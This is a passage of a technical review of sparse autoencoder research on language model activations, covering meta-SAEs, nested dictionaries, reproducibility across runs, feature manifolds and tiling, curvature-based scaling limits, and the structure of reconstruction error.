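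The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents, called meta-latents. It reconstructed each of the 49,152 directions from one of the GPT-2 SAEs with about four meta-latents. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The meta-latents for a rugby latent included ones for sports, references to Ireland and words starting with R.

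The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the directions. Four random meta-latents would explain only about 5% of the variance in random directions, so the latents share a lot of structure. The researchers also gave a language model the explanations of a latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick the original latent from five candidates. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. This test was fairly easy because the four wrong candidates were random latents.

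The meta-latents also resembled the latents of ordinary SAEs of a similar size. Replacing each meta-latent's direction with that of the closest ordinary latent and retraining the encoder made reconstruction only slightly worse. So the 49,152 latents are, to a considerable extent, combinations of a few thousand coarser ones.

GPT-2 may still have a separate feature for Einstein. Bricken and colleagues expected models to give similar directions to features that have similar effects on the output. A model with separate features for Einstein, Bohr and Curie might therefore give all three a shared "physicist" component, and a meta-SAE would find this component whether or not Einstein had his own feature. The 45% of variance that the meta-SAE leaves unexplained could include whatever sets Einstein apart from other German scientists, or it could be noise. One could find out by testing whether later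 layers respond differently to the whole Einstein direction than to the sum of the components the meta-SAE finds.

The researchers are uncertain whether canonical units exist. They studied two language models and did not examine SAEs with millions of latents. They recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

### Nested dictionaries

If sparse training causes splitting and absorption, a different training objective may prevent them. Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, put the latents in a fixed order and train several dictionaries at once. The smallest uses only the first few latents, the next uses those plus some more, and the largest uses all of them. The loss adds up their reconstruction errors:

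‖x − x̂₁‖² + ‖x − x̂₂‖² + … + ‖x − x̂_M‖²

Here x̂₁ is the reconstruction from the smallest dictionary and x̂_M the one from the largest. Bussmann and colleagues also include the usual term for dead latents. The early latents have to give a reasonable reconstruction on their own, so they tend to represent general features and can't rely on later latents to cover important cases.

Suppose the nested dictionaries in the animal example have one, two and three latents. With one latent per feature, the smallest dictionary reconstructs only the animal component. Its squared error over 100 tokens is 35, because it misses one feature on each of 25 tokens and two on each of 5. The middle dictionary's error is 5 and the largest has none, for a total of 40. With one latent per kind of token, the smallest dictionary reconstructs nothing on any dog token, and the errors are 65, 15 and 0, for a total of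 80. Absorption still reduces total activity by 21, so it would lower the total loss only if the penalty per unit of activity were more than about 1.9.

Bussmann and colleagues confirmed the effect on artificial data with a hierarchy of features. In an ordinary SAE, general latents stopped firing when a more specific feature was present. In the Matryoshka SAE, they still fired, and each latent closely matched one true feature.

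On Gemma 2 2B, with 40 latents active per token, absorption was much rarer in Matryoshka SAEs than in ordinary ones, though it still occurred. Matryoshka latents also overlapped less, which suggests that fewer of them represent combinations of features. Matryoshka SAEs left slightly more variance unexplained and took longer to train, but the researchers describe both drawbacks as modest. With larger dictionaries, Matryoshka SAEs often maintained or improved their performance on practical tasks, while other SAEs got worse.

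On the artificial data of Korznikov and colleagues, Matryoshka SAEs were one of the three kinds that missed nearly all the rare features. They found slightly more features of middling frequency than the others but missed some of the most common. The features in this data occurred independently, so there was no hierarchy for the nested dictionaries to preserve. The result is therefore not evidence against using Matryoshka SAEs to reduce absorption, but it does suggest that nesting won't solve the problem of rare features.

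*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) changes the encoder instead to try to extract hierarchical features. It uses matching pursuit, an algorithm that picks latents one at a time, each to fit what the earlier ones left unexplained.

### Do two training runs agree?

If latents correspond to features of the model, two SAEs trained from different random starts should find the same ones. *Position* measures this by pairing each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other so that total similarity is as high as possible, then averaging the pairs' cosine similarities. On Pythia-160M, two TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents scored 0.80. The paper cites earlier work in which standard SAEs overlapped by as little as 30%. The 0.80 score is something of a best case, because the researchers chose the training settings that gave the highest agreement.

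Agreement was much better for common latents than for rare ones:

| Firings per million tokens | Number of latents | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1–2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4–54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
| 54–1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200–26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| 26,700–592,000 | 33 | 0.96 |

The average similarity of 0.80 combines many good matches with some poor ones. About 83% of the pairs had a similarity above 0.58. A language model rated how similar the explanations of paired latents were, giving an average of 8.3 out of 10 for a sample of pairs above 0.58 and 4.1 or less for pairs below it. This suggests that roughly 13,600 of the 16,384 latents reappeared in recognisable form.

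Even the rarest latents matched far better than chance, since the best match for a random direction would have a similarity of only about 0.15. But larger dictionaries mostly add rare latents, which are the least reproducible. A lack of training data may partly explain their low reproducibility. The SAEs were trained on 500 million tokens, so a latent that fires once per million tokens had only about 500 examples.

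Experiments on artificial data show that SAEs from different runs can agree poorly either because they have more latents than they need or because they have too few. With 160 latents for 80 equally common features, the SAEs scored 0.95 against the true features but only 0.77 against each other, because several latents could represent the same feature equally well and each run learned different ones. With 80 latents for 800 features, the SAEs scored 0.75 against the true features and 0.60 against each other, because there were too few latents to represent every feature.

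When some features are more common than others, both problems can occur in the same SAE. In another experiment, the researchers grouped 800 features into ten equal-sized clusters whose frequencies followed Zipf's law. An SAE with 80 latents allocated them to clusters roughly in proportion to each cluster's frequency raised to the power 1.4. By that formula, the most common cluster receives about 38 latents, while the rarest, which is a tenth as common, receives one or two. Two topics can therefore have the same number of features but very different numbers of latents.

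*Position* also gives a mathematical reason to expect TopK SAEs to agree. Under certain conditions, only one dictionary can reconstruct the data exactly with k active latents, apart from changes in order and scale. But for a dictionary of N latents, the theorem requires perfect reconstruction and a special set of k·C(N, k)² examples, which is about 10^200 for 16,384 latents with 32 active. SAEs may agree without meeting these conditions, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

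### Random networks and random directions

Two SAEs could also agree because both reflect the same patterns in text, whether or not the model has learned anything from them. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested a related possibility in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* by training SAEs on Pythia models with random parameters, ranging in size from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They randomised every parameter in some versions and kept the trained token embeddings in another. They also used the models' original parameter values from before training.

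For 100 latents sampled from each SAE, one language model wrote explanations of what the latents respond to. A language model then used each explanation to judge whether the latent fired on highlighted tokens. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped. The gap was wider in small models, which fits Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that similar scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one.

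In a control experiment, Heap and colleagues replaced each token's embedding with fresh random noise every time the token appeared, and the interpretability scores fell almost to chance. This suggests that much of the apparent interpretability in random networks comes from the text itself. A random network still turns the same word into a similar signal each time, and an SAE can learn a latent for that signal.

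The scores did not reflect one difference between the latents of random and trained networks. Latents in random networks tended to fire on only one or a few tokens, while those in later layers of trained networks responded to a wider variety, as abstract features should.

These results also raise a doubt about the completeness test on Claude 3 Sonnet, which used concepts that a single word can express. An SAE trained on a randomised model might also learn latents for the names of common chemical elements before those of rare ones, because the common names appear more often in the text. That can't be the whole explanation for Sonnet, where many latents respond to the same concept in several languages and in images. Running the test on a randomised model would show how much of the relationship between frequency and dictionary size comes from the text alone.

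Korznikov and colleagues randomised parts of the SAE instead. Besides the version whose directions could drift a little from their random starting values, they tested two stricter ones. One froze the decoder directions at their random values and trained only the rest of the SAE. The other froze the encoder directions at random values, so training could not change which patterns each latent detected.

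With about 160 latents active per token, a fully trained SAE explained 85% of the variance, compared with 58% for a random decoder and 60% for a random encoder. Learning the directions therefore makes a large difference to reconstruction, but it made less difference to some other scores. One comparison measured how accurately the single best latent for each of several concepts, such as a text's topic or programming language, detected that concept. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. The trained SAE and the random decoder both reached 70%, and the random encoder reached 65%.

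Almost all the latents in these random versions were also alive. Only 0.5% were dead with a random decoder and 1% with a random encoder, compared with 0.1% in the fully trained SAE. Each dictionary for Gemma 2 2B had 73,728 latents, so about 73,000 alive latents can come from untrained directions. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs in general.

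### From latents to features

The number of alive latents is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the number of features. It can be too high because some latents represent combinations of features, some are near-duplicates, and a continuous feature can take up many latents. For example, nine latents can cover six features of colour and shape. The count can also be too low, because a dictionary can miss rare features or lose general ones to absorption. An SAE with 80 latents, for instance, can be trained on data with 800 features.

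Growth in the count is more informative when the added latents reduce error that the smaller SAE couldn't. The stitching experiments show this for GPT-2, so the smallest dictionaries trained on it missed information in the activations. The proportion of novel latents is a better guide than their total number to whether the count is levelling off. If about 35% of the latents remain novel each time a dictionary doubles, the number of distinct latents grows in proportion to the dictionary. The novel share should fall towards zero if the model's features are running out.

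Even a steady share of novel latents wouldn't prove that the model has more features to find, because combinations of three or more old features can be counted as novel. A stricter count would include only latents that reappear in separate training runs and have no equivalent in a randomised network. It would also have to account for the amount of training data, because a real but very rare feature might not reappear if neither SAE was trained on enough examples of it.

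## Continuous features that absorb many latents

A few features can also fill a large dictionary even when they don't combine. A year, a temperature or a colour can take many values, and a model may arrange those values along a curve or surface instead of giving each one an unrelated direction. Researchers call this a feature manifold. An SAE can cover the manifold with ever narrower latents, each of which lowers the SAE's loss a little without representing a new feature.

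The standard example is the days of the week. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) clustered the latents of an SAE for Mistral 7B, an open language model, and found a cluster whose directions defined a plane. When they projected the model's activations for the days of the week onto this plane, they formed a circle. Similar circles appeared in many layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, though not in all.

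A circle needs two dimensions. If Monday is at 0° and the other days follow at equal steps of about 51°, Tuesday and Sunday both have a horizontal coordinate of 0.62 and differ only in their vertical coordinate.

### Why narrower latents lower the loss

Suppose activations can fall anywhere on a circle of radius 1. Four latents, pointing right, up, left and down, can rebuild every point exactly. A point at 45° needs an activity of 0.71 from each of two latents, for a total of 1.41, while a single latent pointing at 45° could rebuild it with an activity of 1. Since the sparsity penalty is proportional to total activity, adding a latent there lowers the penalty.

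If each point's two nearest latents reconstruct it exactly, the average total activity is 1.27 with four evenly spaced latents, 1.05 with eight and 1.006 with 24. The total cannot go below 1, so adding more latents soon reduces it very little. The reductions are somewhat smaller in practice because, with more than four latents, a ReLU encoder can only approximate the ideal activations.

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained ReLU SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 latents on points from such a circle. The latents spread around the circle, and each fired on a shorter arc as their number grew. This pattern is called tiling. The loss kept falling slightly until the circle had absorbed dozens of latents.

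TopK SAEs have no sparsity penalty, but they can gain from tiling when k is small. With one active latent per point, eight latents evenly spaced around a circle leave an average squared error of 5.0%, and sixteen leave 1.3%. Doubling the number of latents cuts the error by about a factor of four. On a surface with d dimensions, the same improvement takes about 2^d times as many latents, so the error falls much more gradually and many more latents can keep reducing it.

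### Dividing latents among features

When an SAE uses latents to tile a common manifold, it has fewer left for rarer features. To work out how an SAE should divide its latents, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath adapted a model from Ari Brill's *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*. In Brill's model, a neural network divides its capacity among separate clusters of data.

In the adapted version, feature i is present on a fraction p_i of tokens and receives n_i latents. L_i(n_i) is the average loss on that feature when it is present, including both reconstruction error and sparsity penalty. The SAE must minimise

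p₁L₁(n₁) + p₂L₂(n₂) + p₃L₃(n₃) + …

subject to n₁ + n₂ + n₃ + … = N.

The losses add up in this way only if each latent responds to a single feature, the latent's direction stays within the dimensions that feature occupies, and different features occupy perpendicular dimensions. The researchers acknowledge that feature absorption breaks the first assumption and superposition breaks the last. Another assumption of the model is that training finds the best allocation.

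An on-or-off feature needs only one latent, and a second doesn't reduce its loss further, so N latents represent the N most common features, as in the earlier result. For manifolds, the researchers assume that the loss with n latents falls as L(n) = n^(−β), with the same β for every feature. Doubling a feature's latents then halves its loss at β = 1 but reduces it by only 3.4% at β = 0.05. They again assume that p_i is proportional to i^−(1+α).

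At the best allocation, the SAE can't gain by moving a latent from one feature to another. An extra latent for feature i lowers the total loss by about β p_i n_i^(−β−1), so this quantity must be equal for all features that have latents. Solving for n_i gives

n_i ∝ p_i^(1/(1+β)) ∝ i^(−γ), where γ = (1+α)/(1+β)

Let F be the number of features found. The rarest of them has about one latent, so feature i has about (F/i)^γ. Adding these up gives the dictionary size:

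N ≈ F^γ (1 + 2^(−γ) + 3^(−γ) + … + F^(−γ))

If α is below β, γ is below 1, and the sum in brackets grows roughly as F^(1−γ)/(1−γ). The powers of F then combine to give N ≈ F/(1−γ), or

F ≈ N (β − α)/(1 + β)

The number of features found grows in proportion to dictionary size. At α = 0.2 and β = 1, for example, the SAE finds 0.4 features per latent at every size. The loss falls as N^(−α), as it does for on-or-off features.

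If β is below α, γ is above 1, and the sum approaches a constant Z however many features there are. Then

F ≈ (N/Z)^((1+β)/(1+α))

At α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, the number of features found grows as N^0.70, so a dictionary ten times larger finds only five times as many features. The most common feature takes up 34% of all latents and the ten most common take up 71%, no matter how large the dictionary becomes. The loss falls as N^(−β), because most of the remaining loss comes from common manifolds that the SAE is still tiling. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath call this regime pathological.

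### How much harm one manifold can do

The researchers also simulated a milder case, in which only the most common feature is a manifold and all others are either on or off. With α = 0.5 and β much smaller than α, an SAE with 100 million latents used 97 million of them on the manifold and found only 3 million features.

A short calculation with β = 0.05 gives nearly the same result. The manifold's last latent must reduce the loss by as much as the latent for the last on-or-off feature. If the manifold has 97 million latents, one more lowers its loss by 0.05 × (97 million)^(−1.05), or about 2 × 10^(−10). The first latent for the i-th on-or-off feature removes all of that feature's loss, which is i^(−1.5). The two reductions are equal when i is about 2.9 million.

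The outcome depends strongly on α. Repeating the calculation for other values, still with 100 million latents and β = 0.05, gives the following numbers of features found:

| α | Only the most common feature is a manifold | Every feature is a manifold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.9 million | 190,000 |
| 0.34 | 15 million | 610,000 |
| 0.2 | 57 million | 1.9 million |
| 0.07 | 92 million | 5.3 million |

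All four rows are in the pathological regime, since α is above 0.05. But with a single manifold and α = 0.07, 92% of the latents still go to separate features, and the manifold would absorb most of the latents only in dictionaries far larger than anyone could train. The measurements of latent frequencies and concept coverage suggest that α is below about 0.2, so one manifold is probably not a serious problem.

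A large number of manifolds could be. But the right-hand column is a worst case, because it assumes that even a manifold's first few latents reduce the loss only as slowly as a power law with β = 0.05. The first few latents usually remove most of the loss, so training strongly favors an SAE that gives some latents to each manifold before tiling any of them finely.

One of Michaud, Gorton and McGrath's estimates of α is 0.5 to 0.7, but the Gemma Scope frequency curves it is based on don't support values that high.

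Reconstruction error can't easily show how much tiling occurs. If tiling dominated with β = 0.05, error would fall more slowly than most of the exponents fitted to SAEs imply. But a slowly falling contribution from manifolds could be mistaken for the error floor in the GPT-4 law.

### Features that vary in intensity

The value β = 0.05 comes from toy experiments in which Michaud, Gorton and McGrath trained SAEs on points from the surfaces of spheres of various dimensions. For spheres of six to eight dimensions, the loss fell with an exponent of about 0.05 between 100 and 10,000 latents. The higher-dimensional spheres could absorb at least 10,000 latents before the loss levelled off.

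All the points in those experiments were at the same distance from the centre. When the researchers repeated the experiments with distances between 0.5 and 2, the loss levelled off at about two latents per dimension. Covering one dimension takes two latents pointing in opposite directions, because a latent can't have negative activity. The SAE had learned a set of axes for the space, and further latents barely reduced the loss. This happened with both ReLU and JumpReLU, which turns a latent off when its score is below a learned threshold.

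The encoder probably explains the difference. Suppose a latent should fire only within 30° of its direction. For points at distance 1, this requires a threshold of 0.87. With that threshold, the latent also fires on points at distance 2 that are up to 64° away, but misses points at distance 0.5 that lie exactly in its direction. A set of axes works at every intensity, but a fixed threshold can't select a narrow range of angles at all of them.

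Real features probably vary in intensity. In Anthropic's July 2024 notes, Olah argued that if a multidimensional feature behaves linearly, a stronger or weaker version must be the same point scaled away from or towards zero. Each value of the feature then lies along a ray, and different values lie at different angles. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath consider the toy result with varying intensity their strongest argument against pathological scaling.

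The argument is weaker for TopK SAEs, which weren't tested. TopK keeps the k latents with the highest scores instead of comparing each score with a threshold. Apart from the effect of offsets, doubling an activation doubles every score, so TopK keeps the same latents. A TopK SAE could therefore tile a manifold at all intensities, but this would help only if k were too small for each manifold to use as many latents as it has dimensions.

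### Is the weekday circle continuous?

The allocation model also assumes that activations fill the manifold. If they occur only at a few points on it, one latent per point is enough. Olah suggested testing this by checking whether a model represents "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, which would make it more likely that the feature is continuous.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, ran a version of this test on Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-2 XL. They gave the models sentences such as "It was {time} on {day}", with 22 different hours. In Llama, early hours shifted the activation slightly towards the previous day and late hours towards the next, as Engels and colleagues had found. But the shift was at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

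The model didn't seem to use these shifts to represent the hour. When it had to predict an hour, moving the activation along the circle barely changed its prediction. Moving it the same distance in a separate direction associated with early and late hours changed the prediction by one to two hours.

Gupta and colleagues also moved the activation steadily around the circle at an early layer and measured the effect on a late layer and on the output. Both changed little while the activation was near a day's position, but changed a lot as it moved from one day to the next. When the text expressed uncertainty about the day, as in "usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", the activation mostly changed in strength along the existing days' directions instead of moving to an angle between them. The researchers concluded that the model has seven separate states that happen to lie on a circle.

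This matters for dictionary size because seven latents, one for each day, would cover the seven states, and further tiling would help little. The changes in strength are also the kind of variation that stopped tiling in the toy experiments. But weekdays may be unusually discrete, since there are only seven and each has a name. The result is weaker evidence about temperatures or colours, which have no such natural units.

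### Looking for tiling in trained dictionaries

If many latents tile a low-dimensional manifold, neighbouring latents should point in almost the same direction. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath looked for such pairs in Gemma Scope SAEs for the middle of Gemma 2 2B. Latents were closer to their nearest neighbours than random directions are, but few were extremely close. In some SAEs, between 10 and 100 latents had a cosine similarity above 0.97 with their nearest neighbour.

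The researchers checked these latents in an SAE with about 262,000 latents and found that each one's near-duplicate was dead, meaning it never fired in more than 250 million tokens. Many of the live latents in these pairs fired on single digits or letters. They wondered whether the SAE had begun to tile a manifold during training, then lost one latent from each pair as the two came too close together. Either way, the dead latents don't represent finer positions on a curve.

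An SAE with 7,680 latents for Inception-v1, an image model, had many more close pairs. Those latents could be tiling manifolds, but they could also be duplicates, because the sparsity penalty on total activity does little to prevent an SAE from splitting one latent's activity between two identical latents.

The Gemma Scope result is good evidence that latents do not finely tile circles, but much weaker evidence about manifolds with more dimensions. A cosine similarity of 0.97 corresponds to an angle of 14°, so 26 latents evenly spaced on a circle would be that similar to their neighbours. A sphere in eight dimensions would need roughly 100,000 randomly placed latents before a typical nearest neighbour was that close. Yet in the toy experiments, spheres of about that dimension absorbed the most latents.

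Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, also question the use of direction to find tiling. Latents that cover adjacent parts of a manifold need not point in similar directions, but their firing should follow a pattern. A small test used nine latents, three for each of three manifolds in Llama 3.1 8B (colours, days and temperature). Measures based on which latents fire together clearly separated the three groups, but similarity of direction did not.

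One paper distinguishes three ways an SAE can represent a manifold. In capture, a small, fixed set of latents spans the manifold's dimensions and fires for every value. In shattering, each latent covers a separate region of the manifold. In dilution, many partly redundant latents overlap, and no small set accounts for the whole manifold. On artificial data with 48 known manifolds, TopK SAEs moved from shattering to capture and then to dilution as the number of active latents increased, with capture best at about four.

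Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, with 8 or 16 times as many latents as the activation has dimensions (about 33,000 or 66,000). They added latents to the reconstruction of each manifold one at a time, always choosing the one that helped most. On average, the reconstruction kept improving well after the number of latents exceeded the number of dimensions that the manifold occupies. They concluded that these SAEs are in the dilution regime.

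Trained SAEs use more latents on manifolds than they need, but the experiments don't show that the excess keeps growing with dictionary size, which the pathological regime requires. To represent years, most of the SAEs learned some latents for the final digit, which fired every ten years, and others for the decade. Ten of each can identify any year in a century, so an SAE doesn't need increasingly narrow latents to tell years apart.

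Michaud, Gorton and McGrath leave open whether real SAEs are in the pathological regime, because they don't know the frequencies of the features or the shapes of the manifolds. A more direct test would be to train dictionaries of several sizes and count the latents in each that respond to years or colours. If most of the added latents went to tiling such features, the share of these latents would rise with dictionary size.

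### The Geometric Wall

*The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) measured the shape of all the activations at a layer, rather than of individual manifolds, and tested whether that shape predicts how well larger dictionaries work there. The study used 844 Gemma Scope SAEs covering all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B and all 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B.

They described each layer with four measurements, based on 50,000 activations from web text:

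- The intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions in which an activation can vary locally. The estimate compares each point's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. On a line, the second is typically twice as far away as the first, but in 20 dimensions it is only about 3.5% farther.
- The curvature measures how much worse a flat surface fits a point's 200 nearest neighbours than its 30 nearest.
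- The tangent variation measures how much the best-fitting flat surface turns between nearby points.
- The heterogeneity measures how much the intrinsic dimension varies within a neighbourhood.

They then fitted an exponent at each layer for how fast error falls as the dictionary grows, with 50 latents active. Most layers have SAEs of only two sizes (about 16,000 and 65,000 latents for the smaller model, and 16,000 and 128,000 for the larger one), so these fits can't include an error floor.

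Error fell more slowly in layers with higher curvature. Curvature alone explained 98% of the variation in the exponent across layers of the 2B model and 93% in the 9B model. A formula fitted to the 2B model explained 92% of the variation in the 9B model, and one fitted to the 9B model explained 97% in the 2B model.

Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so any quantity that changes smoothly through the network could correlate strongly with the exponents. To check this, Zaher and colleagues left out blocks of layers, along with the layers next to them, and tried to predict the exponents in the missing block. Intrinsic dimension and curvature together explained 83% of the variation in the 2B model and 96% in the 9B model. The best formula based only on a layer's position explained 18% in the 9B model, and in the 2B model every such formula did worse than guessing the average.

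This is strong evidence that shape contains information that depth doesn't, at least within the Gemma 2 family. A second test was less favourable, because shape could not predict the variation that remained after the researchers accounted for a flexible curve in depth, although very little remained.

Six layers, three in each model, have SAEs in enough different sizes to fit an error floor. In both models, the layers with higher curvature and intrinsic dimension also have higher floors. Three layers would fall into the expected order by chance one time in six, so the probability of this happening by chance in both models is about 1 in 36. Zaher and colleagues call this evidence suggestive.

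As with GPT-4, the exponents depend on whether the formula includes a floor. In the 2B model, the three layers' exponents ranged from 0.12 to 0.23 without a floor and from 0.38 to 0.40 with one. Curvature therefore seems to predict the floor more than the rate at which the rest of the error falls. Gao and colleagues' exponent of 0.181 for GPT-4 comes from a formula with a floor, so it isn't directly comparable to the Gemma exponents fitted without one, even though those near five-sixths of the way through the model are within about 0.03 of it.

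Undertraining could account for part of the floors, as with Llama 3.1 8B. The SAEs with a million latents trained on 16 billion tokens, but the researchers estimate they needed about 60 billion. Before fitting, the researchers also removed about 9% of the data points, mostly from the largest dictionaries, because the error rose with size or the improvement sped up. Removing points where improvement sped up makes a floor more likely to fit, because a floor implies that improvement slows down.

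To separate the effects of dimension and curvature, they built 150 artificial manifolds with 4 to 16 dimensions and varying amounts of curvature. On each manifold, they trained TopK SAEs with 256 to 4,096 latents, 32 of which were active at a time. The table covers the 113 curved manifolds with at least seven dimensions.

| | Explained by dimension alone | Explained by curvature alone |
|---|---|---|
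| How fast error fell with dictionary size | 82% | 9% |
| Error with 4,096 latents | 23% | 51% |

The flat manifolds had almost no error, as expected, since 16 active latents are enough to represent any point in a flat 16-dimensional space. A curved manifold bends into further dimensions. Describing how a d-dimensional manifold bends around a point can take up to d(d+1)/2 directions, in addition to the d directions along it. The maximum total is 27 for six dimensions, which 32 active latents can cover, but 35 for seven, which they can't. In the six Gemma layers, the intrinsic dimension was about 15 to 26, so the maximum would be at least 135, far more than 50 active latents can cover.

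These results don't show that the pathological regime applies to Gemma. The allocation model is about the shapes of individual features, but Zaher and colleagues measured the shape of everything the language model represents at a layer. A layer could also have a higher measured dimension and be harder to reconstruct because more on-or-off features are active at once, even if none were continuous.

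The paper argues that curvature leaves some error even with an unlimited dictionary, because a few active latents can span only a flat region. This can't be right, because an unlimited dictionary can have a latent for every activation. But on a 20-dimensional surface, halving the distance between neighbouring latents takes about a million times as many of them. The paper concludes more cautiously that larger dictionaries reduce the error from curvature only slowly over the sizes people can train.

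## The error that larger dictionaries leave behind

Curvature is only one possible source of the error that remains in large dictionaries. The unexplained part of an activation could also contain rare features, other structure that doesn't suit an SAE, mistakes made by the SAE itself, or noise. With the number of active latents fixed, these predict different things as the dictionary size N grows:

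| Source of error | Effect of a larger dictionary |
|---|---|
| Rare features not yet learned | Error keeps falling as a power of N until the features run out |
| Structure that a few active latents can't express | Error stays nearly constant or falls very slowly |
| Mistakes made by the SAE | No fixed trend, but a better encoder or better training reduces the error at the same N |
| Noise | A dictionary ten times larger removes about 9% of the error |

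The last figure follows from the exponent of −0.04 for random data. Such noise would bend the power law for GPT-4, as Gao and colleagues suggested, because the curve flattens once most of the remaining error is noise. A language model's activations are not random once the text is fixed, so "noise" here means variation with no pattern that a sparse dictionary could use.

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tried to find out which of these sources matter. They use "dark matter" to mean all the variance that an SAE leaves unexplained, whereas Olah used the term for rare features that nobody has found yet. Their experiments can help show how far the two overlap.

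### Predicting the error from the activation

They studied 329 SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, from the public collections Gemma Scope and Llama Scope. They used 300 passages of 1,024 tokens and dropped the first 200 tokens of each, because early tokens are easier to reconstruct. This left about 247,000 activations. They fitted linear regressions on 150,000 of these and tested them on the rest.

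One regression predicts the squared length of the error, a single number for each token. The other predicts the whole error vector:

‖x − x̂‖² ≈ a·x

x − x̂ ≈ Bx

As before, x is the activation and x̂ is its reconstruction. The direction a and the matrix B are fitted, and both regressions include a constant.

In summary, Engels and colleagues report that about half of the error vector and more than 90% of its length are linearly predictable. For individual SAEs, the figures range from 15% to 72% for the vector and from 70% to 95% for the squared length. The vector figures are averages over the activation's dimensions. Shi and colleagues point out that such an average can differ from the share of the total error that the regression predicts, because some dimensions vary more than others.

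The regression learned more than the SAEs' tendency to make activations too short. Gemma Scope reconstructions are about 10% shorter than the originals, but if the regression had learned only this shrinkage, the predicted error would have pointed in almost the same direction as the activation. Their cosine similarity was only about 0.5. Simpler predictors of the error's length, such as the token's identity or the number of active latents, also did much worse than the full activation, except in the first few layers.

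They then tested whether a small SAE's error on each token, scaled by a single multiplier, predicts a larger SAE's error on the same token. The predictions were good, though less so for SAEs further apart in size. Larger SAEs mostly have high error in the same contexts as smaller ones.

### Linear and nonlinear error

These regressions split the error into linear error, which B predicts, and nonlinear error, which is the rest. Suppose a model has two features with perpendicular directions and the SAE has a latent for only one of them. The error is then always the other feature's component, which a matrix can pick out exactly, so all of the error is linear.

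In the middle layers of both Gemma models, nonlinear error stayed roughly constant as the dictionary grew with about the same number of latents active. Nearly all the improvement came from lower linear error. In the other layers examined, nonlinear error also fell somewhat as the dictionary grew, but there are too few SAEs for those layers to be sure. Allowing more active latents reduced nonlinear error in the middle layers.

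For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the total error follows 0.186 + 2.708 N^(−0.317). The two parts were about equal in an SAE with 16,384 latents. Combining these figures and keeping nonlinear error constant gives a rough picture of the split:

| Latents | Total error | Nonlinear | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.311 | 0.156 | 0.155 |
| 131,072 | 0.251 | 0.156 | 0.095 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.219 | 0.156 | 0.063 |
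| Unlimited | 0.186 | 0.156 | 0.030 |

The last row is an extrapolation and depends on the fitted floor, with all the uncertainty that involves.

To interpret the split, Engels and colleagues model each activation as a sparse sum of features plus a dense component that no small set of directions can represent. The SAE's error then has three sources: features it hasn't learned, the dense component, and errors in representing the features it has learned, which the 2025 journal version calls "introduced error". They propose that linear error comes mostly from the first two sources and nonlinear error mostly from the third. If so, most of the floor in Gemma comes from the SAEs, and only a small part comes from noise of the kind Gao and colleagues suggested.

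They checked this on data for which they knew the answer. They treated an SAE's reconstructions as real activations, so that every feature was a known latent, and passed them through the SAE again. They switched off some latents to simulate missing features, added random noise to the input to simulate the dense component, and added noise to the output to simulate introduced error. The estimates based on linear regression tracked the two kinds of noise well, with correlations of 0.98 for the dense component and 0.90 for introduced error. However, the test used only features the SAE had already learned, so it did not include a long tail of much rarer features.

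### How different are the two parts?

Engels and colleagues trained one new SAE on the linear part of the 16,384-latent SAE's error and another on the nonlinear part. The SAE for nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for linear error, and its latents scored about five percentage points lower for interpretability. Both differences are in the direction we would expect if nonlinear error contains fewer unlearned features, but they are small. The SAE for nonlinear error still explained 41% of the variance, so it found a lot of structure there.

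Some of that structure could come from the first SAE. Nonlinear error is defined by subtracting the SAE's reconstruction from a linear function of the activation, so it contains traces of the latents in that reconstruction. In a regression, the reconstruction alone predicted 50% of the nonlinear error, but Engels and colleagues warn that this figure may be misleading for this reason.

Both the linear and nonlinear parts of the error affect the language model's predictions. When the researchers added either part back to the reconstruction and ran the later layers on the result, the predictions improved roughly in proportion to the size of that part, perhaps slightly more for linear error.

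They also tried to reduce nonlinear error in two ways. The first kept the SAE's dictionary but replaced its encoder with gradient pursuit, a slower algorithm that searches for a good combination of latents for each activation. With the same number of latents active, total error fell by 3–5%, but nonlinear error hardly changed.

This is some evidence against the idea that mistakes in the SAE's encoder introduce the nonlinear error. The SAE could still introduce it if the latents' directions are wrong, or if the limit on active latents prevents even a good encoder from representing all the features present. Gradient pursuit also doesn't always find the best combination of latents, because it searches step by step.

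The second method used SAEs from earlier in the network. An activation at layer 20 is built from the activation at layer 19 and the outputs of two sublayers, so SAE reconstructions of those components might contain information that the layer-20 SAE misses. These reconstructions predicted 4–14% of the nonlinear error and 6–10% of the total error. This could help researchers who trace computations through several layers, but most of the error remains unexplained.

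### Could rare features alone produce this pattern?

An error that one matrix can predict can still contain millions of rare features. The matrix only has to capture directions in which the SAE tends to miss a large share of the activation, and many rare features can share those directions.

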